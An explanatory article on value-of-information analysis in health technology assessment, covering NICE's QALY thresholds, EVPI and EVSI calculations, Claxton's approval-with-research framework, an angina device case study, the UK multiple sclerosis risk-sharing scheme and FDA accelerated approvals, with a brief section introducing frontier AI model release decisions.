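# Value-of-information analysis in health technology assessment and its use for AI risk regulation

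## How health agencies put a value on evidence

Value-of-information analysis estimates, before anyone runs a study, how much the results would improve a decision. The expected improvement is called the value of information (VOI). The method grew out of statistical decision theory, and health economists have adapted it to health technology assessment (HTA), the evaluation of a treatment's benefits, harms and costs to inform whether a health system should use or pay for it. Agencies seldom have all the evidence they would like when they assess a treatment. They can pay for it now, pay for it while researchers study it, hold it back until study results are available, or refuse it. AI companies, and the governments that might regulate them, face the same kind of choice when a powerful new model is ready and the testing is incomplete.

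In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues guidance on which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should use. New drugs often reach NICE before their trials have long-term results. Vervaart (2024) reports in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* that NICE appraised 229 new cancer drugs between 2011 and 2022. In 158 of those appraisals (69%), fewer than half the patients in the trial had died, and in 85, fewer than a fifth had. When so few patients have died, much of the estimated benefit of a drug meant to lengthen life depends on extrapolating survival beyond the trial data.

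### The QALY, the threshold and net benefit

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is one year of life in full health. To score quality of life, NICE prefers a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, on which people rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula then turns the answers into a single number, based on how good or bad members of the public judge different states of health to be. Full health scores 1, so two years at a score of 0.5 equal one QALY.

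The NHS budget is limited, so money for a new drug comes out of other patients' care. The cost-effectiveness threshold puts a figure on this trade-off by setting how much spending the agency treats as equivalent to one QALY. For most of its history, NICE used a range of about £20,000 to £30,000. The government then decided to raise it, and since April 2026 NICE has applied £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained in its technology appraisals, the process that covers most new medicines. (Treatments for ultra-rare diseases have a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000.) NICE expects the change to add three to five medicines a year to the 70 or so it already recommends. Some health economists think the NHS produces an extra QALY elsewhere for much less than £25,000. If they are right, a drug that only just meets the threshold displaces more health than it adds.

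With a threshold in hand, an agency can put health and money into one unit. Net benefit is the gain from a choice minus what its cost would have bought elsewhere. In QALYs, the net benefit of option *d* is

$$NB_d = H_d - \frac{C_d}{\lambda}$$

where *H* is the health it produces, *C* its cost and λ the threshold. Multiplying through by λ gives the same quantity in pounds.

Suppose a drug costs £10,000 more per patient than current care and adds an average of 0.5 QALYs. At a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, that £10,000 would otherwise buy 0.4 QALYs for other patients, so the drug's net benefit is 0.1 QALYs per patient. At the old lower limit of £20,000, the money would buy 0.5 QALYs for other patients, and the net benefit would be zero.

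### Deciding on the average

The drug's 0.10 is an estimate, and the true figure could be below zero. Medical researchers usually ask whether a difference is statistically significant, meaning too large to put down easily to chance, and treat it as unproven if not. In *The irrelevance of inference*, the health economist Claxton (1999) argued that significance rules are arbitrary and that an agency deciding what to fund should choose the option with the highest mean net benefit, significant or not. If the agency refuses a new drug because the evidence falls short of significance, it has chosen the old one, which on that same evidence is probably worse, and patients bear the loss. In Claxton's view, uncertainty matters only for the separate question of whether to get more information.

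Two trials reanalysed in *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, by Dakin and Wordsworth, show how much this matters. In the first, 580 Scottish couples with unexplained infertility received insemination, a fertility drug or no treatment. Insemination cost more than no treatment and led to six more live births per 100 women, a difference that missed the usual significance cut-off (p = 0.09). An analyst who treats a non-significant difference as zero compares only the costs and chooses no treatment. Claxton's rule favours insemination if the health system would pay £10,000 for an additional live birth, because insemination costs £5,604 for each one. At the £10,000 price, removing the remaining uncertainty would still be worth up to £11.4 million, counting all the UK couples likely to benefit over ten years.

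The second trial is a harder case for the rule. It tested nasal steroids against placebo in 217 children with glue ear. Steroids cost an apparently low £347 per additional child cured, but the probability that they raised the cure rate at all was no more than 65%, and they produced slightly fewer QALYs than placebo. Dakin and Wordsworth doubted that a health service should adopt a drug on such evidence. They suggested that, given the costs of adopting the drug and later reversing the decision, it might be better to allow it only within a study.

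Outside health economics, the rule is close to common sense. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the use of prediction models in medicine, gives the example of a statistician choosing between two bus routes. The statistician should take the route that looks faster on the data so far, and might also collect more bus times for the next trip. The two decisions are separate in this case because riding the bus does not stop the statistician from collecting more data, whereas approving a drug can prevent further data collection.

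### Pricing a study before running it

The invented drug's half a QALY is an average of two possibilities. There is a 60% chance that it adds 0.7 QALY and a 40% chance that it adds only 0.2. Its cost displaces 0.4 QALY, so it has a 60% chance of a net gain of 0.3 QALY and a 40% chance of a net loss of 0.2. (The arithmetic would be the same for a free drug that did direct harm in the bad case.) The mean net gain is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.10 QALY, so on present evidence the agency should adopt the drug, despite a 40% chance that this is a mistake.

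Now suppose that somebody could tell the agency which case is true. In the good case it would adopt the drug and gain 0.3; in the bad case it would refuse and lose nothing. Before it hears the answer, it can expect 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The difference between 0.18 and 0.10 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), here 0.08 QALY per patient. The general formula, as *Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations* (2015) gives it, is

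$$EVPI = E_\theta\left[\max_d NB_d(\theta)\right] - \max_d E_\theta\left[NB_d(\theta)\right]$$

where θ stands for everything uncertain (how well the drug works, what it costs) and *E* for an average over that uncertainty. In the first term the agency learns the truth and then chooses. In the second it chooses first. The idea goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961, and *Value of Information* (2017) gives the reason it is useful: no study can be worth more than perfect information, so EVPI caps what anyone should spend on research. If the cap is lower than the price of the cheapest useful trial, the analysis can stop there.

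Real studies are imperfect. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of a particular one:

$$EVSI = E_X\left[\max_d E_{\theta|X}\left[NB_d(\theta)\right]\right] - \max_d E_\theta\left[NB_d(\theta)\right]$$

Here *X* is the data the study would produce. Nobody has the data yet, so analysts average over the possible results. In the procedure Vervaart describes, the analyst draws thousands of plausible values of θ from the current evidence, simulates the data set the study would yield under each value, and works out which option would look best given that data set.

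For the invented drug, suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever case is true. It has a 56% chance of a favourable result, after which the agency would adopt the drug. After an unfavourable result, the drug's expected net benefit falls below zero and the agency refuses it. Averaged over both outcomes, the agency can expect 0.128 QALY per patient, so the EVSI is 0.028, about a third of the EVPI. Information has value in this framework only if it could change a decision. A study that is right less than about 69% of the time therefore has no value, because the drug's expected net benefit would still be above zero after an unfavourable result and the agency would adopt it anyway.

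The last step is to set the study's value against its price. EVSI is a figure per patient, so the analyst multiplies it by the number of patients whose treatment the result could still affect. That number depends on how long the question will stay relevant before a new drug or a price cut overtakes it; Vervaart reports that analysts have used 5 to 15 years. The expected net benefit of sampling is then

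$$ENBS = P \times EVSI - C_{study} - H_{withheld}$$

where *P* is the number of patients, *C* the cost of the study and *H* the health that patients forgo if the agency withholds the treatment while the study runs, all in the same unit. A positive figure means that the study is worth doing.

### Four verdicts

The subtraction of health forgone is where research and adoption meet. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies*, set out four verdicts that an agency can reach:

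- **Approve**: the health service may use the technology generally, with no condition about evidence.
- **Approval with research**: it may use the technology generally while researchers gather further evidence.
- **Only in research**: it may use the technology only inside a study until the evidence is in.
- **Reject**: it should not use the technology.

Suppose 10,000 patients a year could take the hypothetical drug, the question stays relevant for five years, and a two-year study would settle it permanently. The expected net gains in QALYs are as follows.

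| Verdict | Years 1–2 | Years 3–5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Approval with research | 2,000 | 5,400 | 7,400 |
| Only in research | 0 | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Approval with research is clearly the best option. Patients have the drug from the start, and from the third year the agency acts on the study's findings, which raises the value per patient from 0.10 to 0.18. The total of 7,400 depends on the agency withdrawing the drug if the results are unfavorable. If the agency would not withdraw it, the study changes nothing and the total falls to 5,000.

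It also assumes that the study can go ahead. Claxton and colleagues point out that approval often prevents this, because the manufacturer can already sell the drug and has little reason to pay for more trials, and doctors may think it unethical to randomise patients to go without a drug that NICE has recommended. Approval with research is then no longer an option, and holding back yields 5,400 QALYs against 5,000 for approving, an advantage of 400. If the study costs £5 million, which at £25,000 per QALY is 200 QALYs of care elsewhere, the advantage falls to 200. The formula gives the same answer: 30,000 patients times 0.08 is 2,400, less 200 for the study and less the 2,000 that patients in the first two years go without.

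An agency can therefore be right to restrict a drug to use "only in research" even when it expects the drug to be good value. Under Claxton's 1999 rule, the agency would have approved the drug. The later work keeps that rule but also counts the loss of evidence that approval would cause against approving.

The study's margin over immediate approval is thin. If the study took about three months longer, approval would be the better choice even if the study were free. Approval would also be better if the study were right less than about 95% of the time, or if the price were cut slightly. On average benefit alone, the drug is worth buying at up to £12,500, but where approval rules out the study, immediate approval is the better choice only below roughly £9,700. Claxton and colleagues make the general point that the price at which an agency should approve a technology outright is always lower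 than the price at which the technology merely looks cost-effective.

The net gain of 400 QALYs also raises a question of fairness, because patients in the first two years give up 2,000 QALYs in expectation so that patients in the last three can gain 2,400. Claxton and colleagues treat the equal weighting of present and future patients as an ethical assumption, and the result here depends on it. An agency that valued a future patient's health at less than five-sixths of a present patient's would approve.

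Agencies more often give a verdict of "only in research" to a drug that looks like poor value but might turn out well. If the invented drug's chance of success falls to 30%, it loses 0.05 QALY per patient on average. Approving it outright would lose 2,500 QALYs over the five years, while studying it first would gain 2,700. In the less common case where the evidence comes only from wide use, as it may with rare side effects, approval with research would still gain 1,700. An agency can therefore have good reason to approve something it expects to be bad value, provided it learns from doing so and acts on what it learns.

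The other complication is an irrecoverable cost, which is a cost of adoption that the health service cannot get back if it later reverses its decision. For example, the 60% drug might need special clinics that have no other use, even if the study could run alongside approval. If the NHS approves the drug now, it will certainly pay for the clinics, but if it waits, it will pay only if the study is favourable. Once the clinics cost more than £125 million (5,000 QALYs), waiting is better, even though approval no longer prevents the research. The gain from keeping the choice open is called option value. Claxton and colleagues built all of these considerations into a checklist of seven questions.

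The example leaves out the patients in the trial, some of whom would get the drug early, which makes holding back look slightly worse than it is. In the example, the health service changes its practice on the day the results come out, although appraisal and price negotiations can take many months. A QALY in year five also counts the same as one today. Analysts normally discount later years, and at 3.5% a year, the rate that Dakin and Wordsworth used, the advantage of holding back falls from 400 QALYs to about 200, which the £5 million cost of the study then cancels.

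Agencies calculate the value of information less often than the literature might suggest. Drummond, Federici and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage with evidence development for medical devices in Europe*, studied schemes that pay for a device on condition that somebody collects more data. They found that most of the countries running these schemes did not formally compare the costs and benefits of the possible decisions. This is partly because the calculation needs a full model of the treatment's costs and effects, with probabilities assigned to every uncertain input, and many devices have no such model.

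### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Its developer trains it on large amounts of text and other data, producing a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. The same model may write software for one person and answer a medical question for another. Unlike a drug submitted to NICE, it has no named disease or rough count of patients, and its effects, good or bad, can fall on people who never use it.

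Developers release these models in two main ways. A hosted model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. The provider can watch for misuse, change the model, limit it to certain customers or withdraw it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Nobody can recall the copies, so publishing weights is an almost completely irreversible adoption decision. Developers make most of these decisions, including when to release a model, who can use it first and whether to publish its weights. A drug company, by contrast, can set its price and submit its trials, but does not decide whether the NHS will pay.

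## Adopt, study or refuse: an angina device put through seven questions

The checklist that Claxton and colleagues wrote for NICE in 2012 takes an agency from an estimate of a technology's value to one of the four verdicts. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies with, without, or only*, restated it for health systems in general. The agency answers yes or no to seven questions:

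1. On average, does the technology look cost-effective?
2. Would approval commit significant costs that the health service could never recover?
3. Does more research look worthwhile at first sight?
4. Could that research go ahead if the health service approved the technology? (For a technology that looks like poor value, the question is whether the research could go ahead without approval.)
5. Will time settle other uncertainties, such as future prices?
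6. Allowing for delays and other limits, would the research be worth its cost?
7. Would approving now gain more than it gives up?

An agency can sometimes decide without answering all seven questions. NICE turned down omalizumab, a drug for severe allergic asthma, for children aged 6 to 11. The drug cost £93,844 per QALY, and in the analysts' simulations it had virtually no chance of being good value. More research could not change the decision at that price, so the answer to question 3 is no and the agency can reject the drug at that point.

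Claxton and colleagues traced every combination of answers and found 35 routes to a verdict. Of the 23 that begin with a technology that looks cost-effective, only 12 end in outright approval. Another five allow use only in research, three end in approval with research and three end in rejection. Of the 12 routes that begin with a technology that looks like poor value, none ends in outright approval, but two end in approval with research.

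### The machine and its evidence

Enhanced external counterpulsation is a treatment for stable angina, a long-term condition in which narrowed arteries restrict the heart's blood supply and cause chest pain. Staff wrap cuffs around the patient's calves and thighs, and a machine inflates and deflates them to push more blood towards the heart. A course usually takes 35 one-hour sessions over four to seven weeks. NICE never appraised the treatment, but the NHS's research funders commissioned the kind of assessment that NICE uses. Claxton and colleagues used the treatment as one of their four case studies.

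The evidence came from one randomised trial, which compared a working machine with an inactive one. Patients on the working machine gained about 0.07 on the quality-of-life score over the first year. The trial stopped at 12 months, so the analysts asked five UK experts how likely a patient was to keep the benefit from one year to the next. Their pooled estimates were 76% for the second year, 74% for the third and 72% for each year after that.

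### Value on average, and money that cannot come back

Over a patient's lifetime the treatment costs an average of £4,744, including some repeat sessions, and adds 0.245 QALYs, which works out at £19,391 per QALY. Claxton and colleagues used a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, at which the same money would buy 0.237 QALYs for other patients. The net gain is therefore 0.0074 QALYs per patient, or less than three days of full health. About 109,800 people could have the treatment straight away and another 9,500 would become eligible each year, so the total net gain over ten years is 1,405 QALYs. The answer to question 1 is yes, but it would change to no if the cost of a course rose by just over 3%.

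For question 2, the obvious irrecoverable cost is the machine, which costs £90,000 and lasts ten years. Analysts normally spread that cost over the patients who will use it, here 12 a year at about £900 each. This works if the NHS uses the machine for all ten years. If the agency withdraws approval after three, the NHS will have paid for seven years of treatment that nobody receives. Nationally, the machines would cost £170 million, 19% of the total bill.

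Claxton and colleagues also count a less obvious irrecoverable cost. The NHS pays for a course of treatment at the start, while the patient's benefit builds up over years. For the average patient, the health gained takes 14 years to make up for the health that the money would have bought elsewhere. For the whole population it takes 17 years, because new patients keep starting treatment. If a study then shows that the benefit is too small, the NHS cannot get back what it spent on patients already treated.

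Nearly every treatment costs money before it does good, so an upfront cost is a reason to hold back only if the patient can wait. Someone with stable angina can go without the machine for three years and still have the course if the results are favourable. But someone who arrives at hospital with a blocked artery needs a decision that day, and delay keeps no option open. Claxton and colleagues call irrecoverable costs "significant" only if they might change the verdict, which requires that new information may arrive and that the commitment can wait for it. Both conditions hold for the angina machine, so the answer to question 2 is yes.

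### What research could add

The machine has only a 42.8% chance of being good value, even though its average net gain is positive. In the good cases it would gain about 25,000 QALYs on average, and in the bad cases it would lose about 16,000. Removing all the uncertainty would be worth 9,287 QALYs (the EVPI for the whole population), over six times the expected gain from approving the machine. That is worth £186 million, and Claxton and colleagues put the cost of a trial at between £1.5 million and £10 million, so the answer to question 3 is clearly yes.

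Question 4 depends on which uncertainty matters most, so the analysts worked out the value of removing the uncertainty in each input separately. Knowing the exact size of the first-year gain would be worth 8,511 QALYs, while knowing how long the benefit lasts would be worth 2,709. The first-year gain matters more, even though a trial had measured it and the rest came from five people's opinions, because the model carries it forward into every year in which the patient keeps the benefit. A gain of 0.068 instead of 0.072 would be enough to make the machine poor value.

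To measure the gain reliably, researchers have to assign patients to the machine or to ordinary care at random, because otherwise the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the treatment. Such a trial can seldom continue after approval, but other kinds of research can. In another of the case studies, on three drugs for psoriatic arthritis, it was more valuable to learn how patients' disability progresses over time, which doctors can record in a register while the drugs are in general use. For the angina machine, the answer to question 4 is probably no, but Claxton and colleagues worked out the verdict for both answers.

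Question 5 covers events that may change the decision whether or not anyone does more research. The analysts looked for a likely price change, a rival treatment and other studies under way, and found none, so the answer is no. They said this information was surprisingly hard to find because much of it is proprietary. The question mattered more for clopidogrel, an anti-clotting drug that NICE appraised in 2004, seven years before its patent was due to expire. The analysts assumed that the price would fall to a quarter of its original level when the patent expired. At that price the drug is more clearly good value, so a trial that reports at about the same time would add less.

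For question 6 the analysts had to replace instant, perfect information with a study that takes time. If the NHS has already approved the machine and the results arrive a year later, the value of the results falls from 9,287 QALYs to 3,435. Most of the drop comes from the 109,800 existing patients, who by then have been treated and can no longer benefit from the findings. After three years the value is 2,577 QALYs, and after eight it is 674.

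Early results therefore matter more than complete ones. Following patients for four years instead of one would resolve slightly more of the uncertainty, but the results could not arrive before the fourth year, when they would be worth 2,170 QALYs. The results of a one-year trial that reported after two years would be worth 2,827 QALYs. Even the £10 million trial costs the equivalent of only 500 QALYs, so the answer to question 6 is yes as long as the results arrive within about eight years.

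### The verdict

Question 7 compares approval with the alternatives. The table shows the QALYs gained from each verdict over ten years, compared with rejecting the machine and before subtracting the cost of the research. The figures are calculated as if the study removed all the uncertainty.

| Verdict | Results after 3 years | Results after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Only in research | 7,596 | 4,012 |
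| Approval with research | 3,982 | 2,434 |
| Approve | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |

"Only in research" is the best option, even if the trial could run alongside general use. If the NHS approved the device now, it would buy the machines and treat the large group of existing patients before it knew whether the treatment was worth the money. If it waited for the trial results, it would treat those patients only if the results were good. They would lose little by waiting, because the expected net gain from treating them is small.

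The answer to question 2, whether there are significant irrecoverable costs, determines this verdict. If there were none and a trial could run alongside approval, the verdict would be approval with research. Because there are such costs, withholding approval is better as long as the trial results arrive within nine years.

If the NHS holds the machine back, patients benefit from the decision only if someone completes a trial. On the figures in the table, holding back is better than approval with research if the chance of a completed trial is above roughly 28% for results after three years, or 47% for results after seven. A new treatment could also make the machine obsolete. If that happened after five years, even a one-year trial would be worth paying for only if it reported before the fourth year.

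A higher threshold could also change the verdict on the same clinical evidence. At £30,000 per QALY, the upper limit of NICE's range at the time, the machine has a 70% chance of being good value. Its expected gain rises from 1,405 QALYs to 16,334, so existing patients give up much more by waiting for a study, and the most that research could add falls from 9,287 QALYs to 2,774.

### Good value, but only in research

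A technology that looks cost-effective may still be best restricted to research if approval would prevent the necessary study, as with the hypothetical drug earlier, or commit money that the agency would do better to hold until the results arrive. Both problems probably apply to the angina device.

NICE recommended up to 12 months of clopidogrel, alongside aspirin, for people who had just had a type of heart emergency and faced a moderate to high risk of another. Compared with a six-month course, the full 12 months cost £18,663 for each extra QALY, so the drug passed question 1. The answer to question 2 is no, because these patients cannot wait for a trial. The most valuable evidence concerned the drug's effect on deaths, and collecting it would probably require a randomised trial that could not run after approval.

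The verdict on clopidogrel therefore depends on question 7, particularly on how long the trial takes. While it runs, most new patients go without a drug that is probably good value. Allowing for the later price cut and a trial cost of £10 million, Claxton and colleagues found that NICE would do better to restrict the drug to research than to approve it only if the results came within three years.

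The two cases also differ in whether the patients who lose out while evidence is gathered later benefit from it. With clopidogrel, today's patients lose out and different people benefit later. Many of the angina patients who wait for the results will live to benefit from them, although some will die first or become too ill to benefit as much.

### Poor value, but approved with research

The opposite case, in which an agency approves a technology it expects to be poor value, is rarer. Researchers can usually test a technology without general approval, so the agency can reject it or allow it only in a study. Claxton and colleagues set three conditions for approving it anyway: the research must be impossible without approval, its long-run benefits must exceed its costs, and the difference must outweigh the health lost by using a poor-value technology in the meantime.

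They had in mind evidence that comes only, or much more easily, from wide use, such as evidence on rare side effects, improvements as staff gain experience, or which patients benefit most. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one user in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people will probably miss it, while a register of 100,000 users should record about ten cases. Wide use may also be needed to find out whether a change in a blood test leads to longer life.

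If research without approval is possible but expensive, the agency should compare the extra cost with the health it would lose by approving. Irrecoverable costs count against approval here too, because an agency that rejects a technology can usually approve it later at little cost. None of the four case studies ended in approval with research for a technology that looked like poor value, so this part of the framework is supported only by reasoning.

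### What the seven questions leave to judgement

The largest judgement in the angina case concerned the experts' opinions about whether the benefit would last, which the analysts turned into probabilities for each year. Many assessments would instead have presented separate scenarios. The machine costs £65,292 per QALY if the benefit lasts one year, £26,531 if it lasts four years, and £5,767 if it lasts for life. Within each scenario, more research seems to be worth fairly little, and a simple weighted average of the three research values is only 1,442 QALYs.

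That average leaves out the uncertainty about which scenario is true. When Claxton and colleagues included it, using weights taken from the experts' answers, the value of research rose to more than 13,000 QALYs. Most of that came from learning how long the benefit lasts, whereas in the original analysis most of the value came from learning the first-year gain. Analysts can therefore use the same five opinions to support either a short trial or a long one.

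Other judgements have no formula. Claxton and colleagues give no cut-off for a "significant" irrecoverable cost. They chose a ten-year period of use for the angina machine as a proxy for unpredictable price changes and inventions. An agency such as NICE does not decide which publicly funded trials go ahead, so it has to guess whether anyone will run the study, how long it will take and how much uncertainty it will resolve. Claxton and colleagues proposed a Research Advisory Committee to advise on these points. NICE would routinely answer the first five questions, and would answer the last two, with the committee's advice, only if a research verdict was still possible.

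An only-in-research verdict also raises ethical problems. Patients can get the treatment on the NHS only by joining a trial, which may look like coercion. Claxton and colleagues thought it was not, because patients who refuse still receive the usual care. A harder objection is that trial doctors are supposed to be unsure which treatment is better. The model for the angina machine assumed that it always improves quality of life in the first year, so the only doubt was whether it helps enough to justify the cost. Claxton and colleagues suggested that doubt about the size of a benefit might be enough to justify a trial, but research ethics committees would have to agree.

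The 2016 paper also leaves each health system to decide how to measure health and how to value what it gives up. The seven questions stay the same whatever unit the system chooses, but questions 6 and 7 compare gains with losses, so an agency needs a common unit to answer them.

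## Whether conditional approval has delivered the promised evidence

Claxton and colleagues had no worked example of one verdict, approving a treatment that looks like poor value on condition that somebody studies it. But the NHS had been running such an arrangement since 2002, when it began paying for four multiple sclerosis drugs that NICE had just turned down.

The value of this kind of approval depends on the study that follows. The hypothetical drug with a 30% chance of success was worth approving only because a study would follow. Approving it is better than refusing it only if there is more than about a 60% chance that the study reports on time and the NHS acts on the result.

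### The deal of 2002

Multiple sclerosis is a lifelong disease of the nervous system. Most patients begin with relapses, from which they recover fully or in part, and many later decline steadily. The drugs (glatiramer acetate and three versions of beta interferon) cut relapses by about 30% in trials lasting two to three years. Disability builds up over decades, and the trials provided much less evidence about it. Barham's *Real world cost effectiveness* reports that analysts working for NICE estimated that the drugs were poor value over 10 or 15 years but better value over 20.

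NICE refused the multiple sclerosis drugs in January 2002. Patients, doctors and manufacturers objected strongly, and NICE invited the Department of Health and the companies to find an acceptable way to supply the drugs. Under the terms set out in *The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* (Pickin, Cooper and colleagues, 2009), the NHS would pay for the drugs while researchers followed a group of patients for ten years. The parties would hold reviews every two years and adjust prices to keep the cost per QALY at or below £36,000. Accounts differ on whether prices could also rise. NICE's *Committee discussion*, from its later re-appraisal, describes the price as able to move either way, while Barham reports that it could only fall.

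The reasoning was sound. Almost any drug that does some good is worth buying at some price, and the follow-up was supposed to find that price so that the health service could adjust what it paid.

### Ten years of patients and nobody to compare them with

Recruitment took three years, although the organisers had hoped to have enough patients by the end of 2003. Doctors scored each patient once a year on the Expanded Disability Status Scale, which runs from 0 (a normal examination) to 10 (death from multiple sclerosis). A patient at 6 needs a stick to walk 100 metres. Analysts then converted the scores into estimates of quality of life.

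Every patient in the scheme got a drug. Pickin and colleagues, who ran the first phase, explain that many patients and doctors would not have accepted random assignment to no treatment, because the drugs were already known to reduce relapses. A trial could have compared the drugs with one another, but the companies refused.

The researchers therefore had to use old Canadian records to predict how the same patients would have fared untreated. They calculated how often an untreated Canadian patient moved from one disability score to another within a year, then applied those probabilities year by year, beginning with the British patients' starting scores. The difference between predicted and observed disability was the estimated effect of the drugs. This estimate depended on the Canadian patients being comparable to the British ones.

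### The first result

In December 2009, seven years into the scheme, Boggild, Palace and colleagues published its two-year results in *Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme*. Treated patients had deteriorated faster than predicted, and faster even than the untreated Canadian patients. Straight Statistics' *NHS nil, Drug Industry 5*, a hostile account of the scheme, concludes that under a literal reading of the rules, the companies should have been paying the NHS to use their drugs. Prices did not change, and Boggild and colleagues judged it too early to conclude anything about value for money.

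They had a point. The Canadian records, from Ontario, did not allow for a patient's score to improve. Patients' scores go up and down, and in the early British data 913 patients had improved on average while 1,195 had got worse. The analysts had applied a "no improvement" rule to the British patients as well. When they used the raw starting scores instead, the result changed from much worse than predicted to better than predicted. A price cut in 2009 would have been based on a comparison that the researchers soon discarded.

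But the deal had no provision for a failed comparison, so the decision about what to do fell to a committee that was not neutral. According to Straight Statistics, most of those responsible for running the scheme had an interest in its success. They included patient charities and the neurologists' association. One of the charities, the MS Trust, had campaigned against NICE's refusal and handled the scheme's day-to-day running. The local NHS bodies that paid for the drugs had no seat on the advisory group. The health economist James Raftery estimated that the scheme cost £50 million a year or more, most of it for the drugs.

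### What the later results showed

For the later analyses, the researchers switched to British Columbia records of 978 patients who would have qualified for the drugs between 1980 and 1995, before the drugs were widely available there. They also added a second statistical model that estimates each patient's own course over time.

| Analysis | Comparison | Loss of quality of life against prediction |
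|---|---|---|
| Year 2 (2009) | Ontario | Greater than in untreated patients |
| Year 6 (2015) | British Columbia | 42% smaller |
| Year 10 (2018) | British Columbia | 23–24% smaller |

The drugs passed at year six. Duddy and Palace give the target as a 38% reduction in *The UK Risk-Sharing Scheme for interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis*. The final results are harder to interpret. In *Assessing the long-term effectiveness of interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis*, Palace, Duddy and colleagues (2018) estimated that the drugs delayed patients' need for a walking stick by about four years. On the disability scale, one model estimated that the drugs slowed the disease by 28% and the other by 7%, although the second estimate rose to 24% when the analysts let the chance of getting worse vary over time.

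In both models, the benefit faded. Among patients who joined at the relapsing stage, treatment had reduced lost quality of life by 24% in one model and 31% in the other by year ten. Both figures are below the 38% that a drug needed at year six to be cost-effective. Part of the drop comes from a stricter method, since the final analysis included patients who had switched to newer drugs and the earlier one left them out. Most of the drop remains when the method is held constant, with one model's estimate falling from 38% at year six to 24% at year ten.

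The estimated effect at two years, 0.22 points on the disability scale, is close to the 0.25 that reviewers got by pooling randomised trials. This is the best check on the whole exercise, but no trial lasted long enough to check the later years. Pickin and colleagues had warned that multiple sclerosis might be getting milder, in which case comparison with patients from the 1980s would make any modern treatment look better than it is. Palace and colleagues found no such trend in newer patients from British Columbia and Wales. The drugs probably slow the disease, but a randomised control group would have given a much better estimate of how much.

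### How the prices fell

The scheme ended in 2016 and NICE appraised the drugs again. Because the scheme's data covered ten years and ordinary NHS patients, NICE's committee preferred them to the trial data. The committee assumed that the drugs' effect would halve after year ten.

NICE's *Beta interferon and glatiramer acetate for treating multiple sclerosis* (2017), a set of committee slides, records that NICE shared its main conclusions with the companies after a meeting in May 2017 and that two of them then offered new discounts. A first draft of the guidance recommended only one drug, Extavia. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *NICE Approves Multiple Sclerosis Drugs After Prices Are Reduced* (2018), NICE also recommended three other drugs after their makers cut the prices. Bayer, the maker of Betaferon, had not responded in 2017, and NICE rejected its drug.

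The companies made concessions within about a year once a committee could refuse them, after a formula had failed to change prices on the one result that called for a cut. Extavia also poses a problem for anyone designing such a scheme. It is the same drug as Bayer's Betaferon, but is sold by Novartis and came on the market too late to take part. Bayer had paid a fifth of the central cost of collecting and analysing the data. NICE applied the evidence to both products, approved Extavia, whose maker had contributed nothing, and rejected Betaferon because of its price.

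The long wait also put later decisions at risk of error. While the scheme ran, NICE recommended several newer and often more expensive drugs by comparing them with the old ones, assuming that the scheme kept the old ones good value for money. A mistake in the first decision could therefore carry over into the later ones, and a price cut in 2018 could not undo those decisions.

### Other approvals tied to research

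NICE has more often asked for research when refusing a technology than when approving one. *When Does NICE Recommend the Use of Health Technologies* (Longworth, Youn and colleagues, 2013) found that "only in research" verdicts in NICE's guidance went mostly to technologies that NICE considered poor value, usually because nobody knew how well they worked compared with the alternatives. When NICE approved a technology and asked for research, the missing evidence was typically about long-term effects, as it was for multiple sclerosis. This fits the theory, because short-term effects can be tested before approval but long-term effects are harder to wait for.

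Researchers working with Drummond interviewed officials from 22 European countries and found that seven ran conditional payment programmes for medical devices, with 78 schemes in total. All seven gave relatively little attention to evaluating the schemes, either while they were running or at the end.

The largest experiment with conditional approval is in the United States, where the medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious disease on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The law then obliges the company to complete confirmatory trials (Towse and Fenwick 2021, *It takes two to tango*). In 2022 the US health department's inspector general counted 278 drug applications with accelerated approval, of which 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Some of those approvals were recent, but 35 of the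 104 had at least one trial past its planned completion date.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (*JAMA*, 2024) followed up 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 63% to full approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 22%, and 15% were still pending. Only 43% had a confirmatory trial showing that patients lived longer or better, so many of the conversions rested on further indirect evidence of benefit.

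Withdrawal can be slow even when trial results are clear. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. Results from a trial in about 1,700 women showed in 2019 that the drug did not work. The manufacturer contested withdrawal, and American doctors could still prescribe Makena until April 2023.

### Why the evidence comes late, or changes nothing

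After approval, good trial results leave a company's sales roughly unchanged, while bad ones may end them. Towse and Fenwick add that a company's willingness to run a trial depends on what it privately expects to find, so companies may be least willing to run the trials that payers most need. Payers also worry that the promise of conditional approval encourages companies to collect less evidence before approval. A rival can also benefit from a study that somebody else funded, as Extavia shows.

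The loss of a comparison group, as in the multiple sclerosis scheme, is harder to repair with money.

Officials are also reluctant to withdraw what they have approved. Patients who take a drug and believe it helps are more visible than the people elsewhere in the health service who would have benefited from the money. Towse and Fenwick note that an agency may fear losing credibility if it keeps reversing its decisions.

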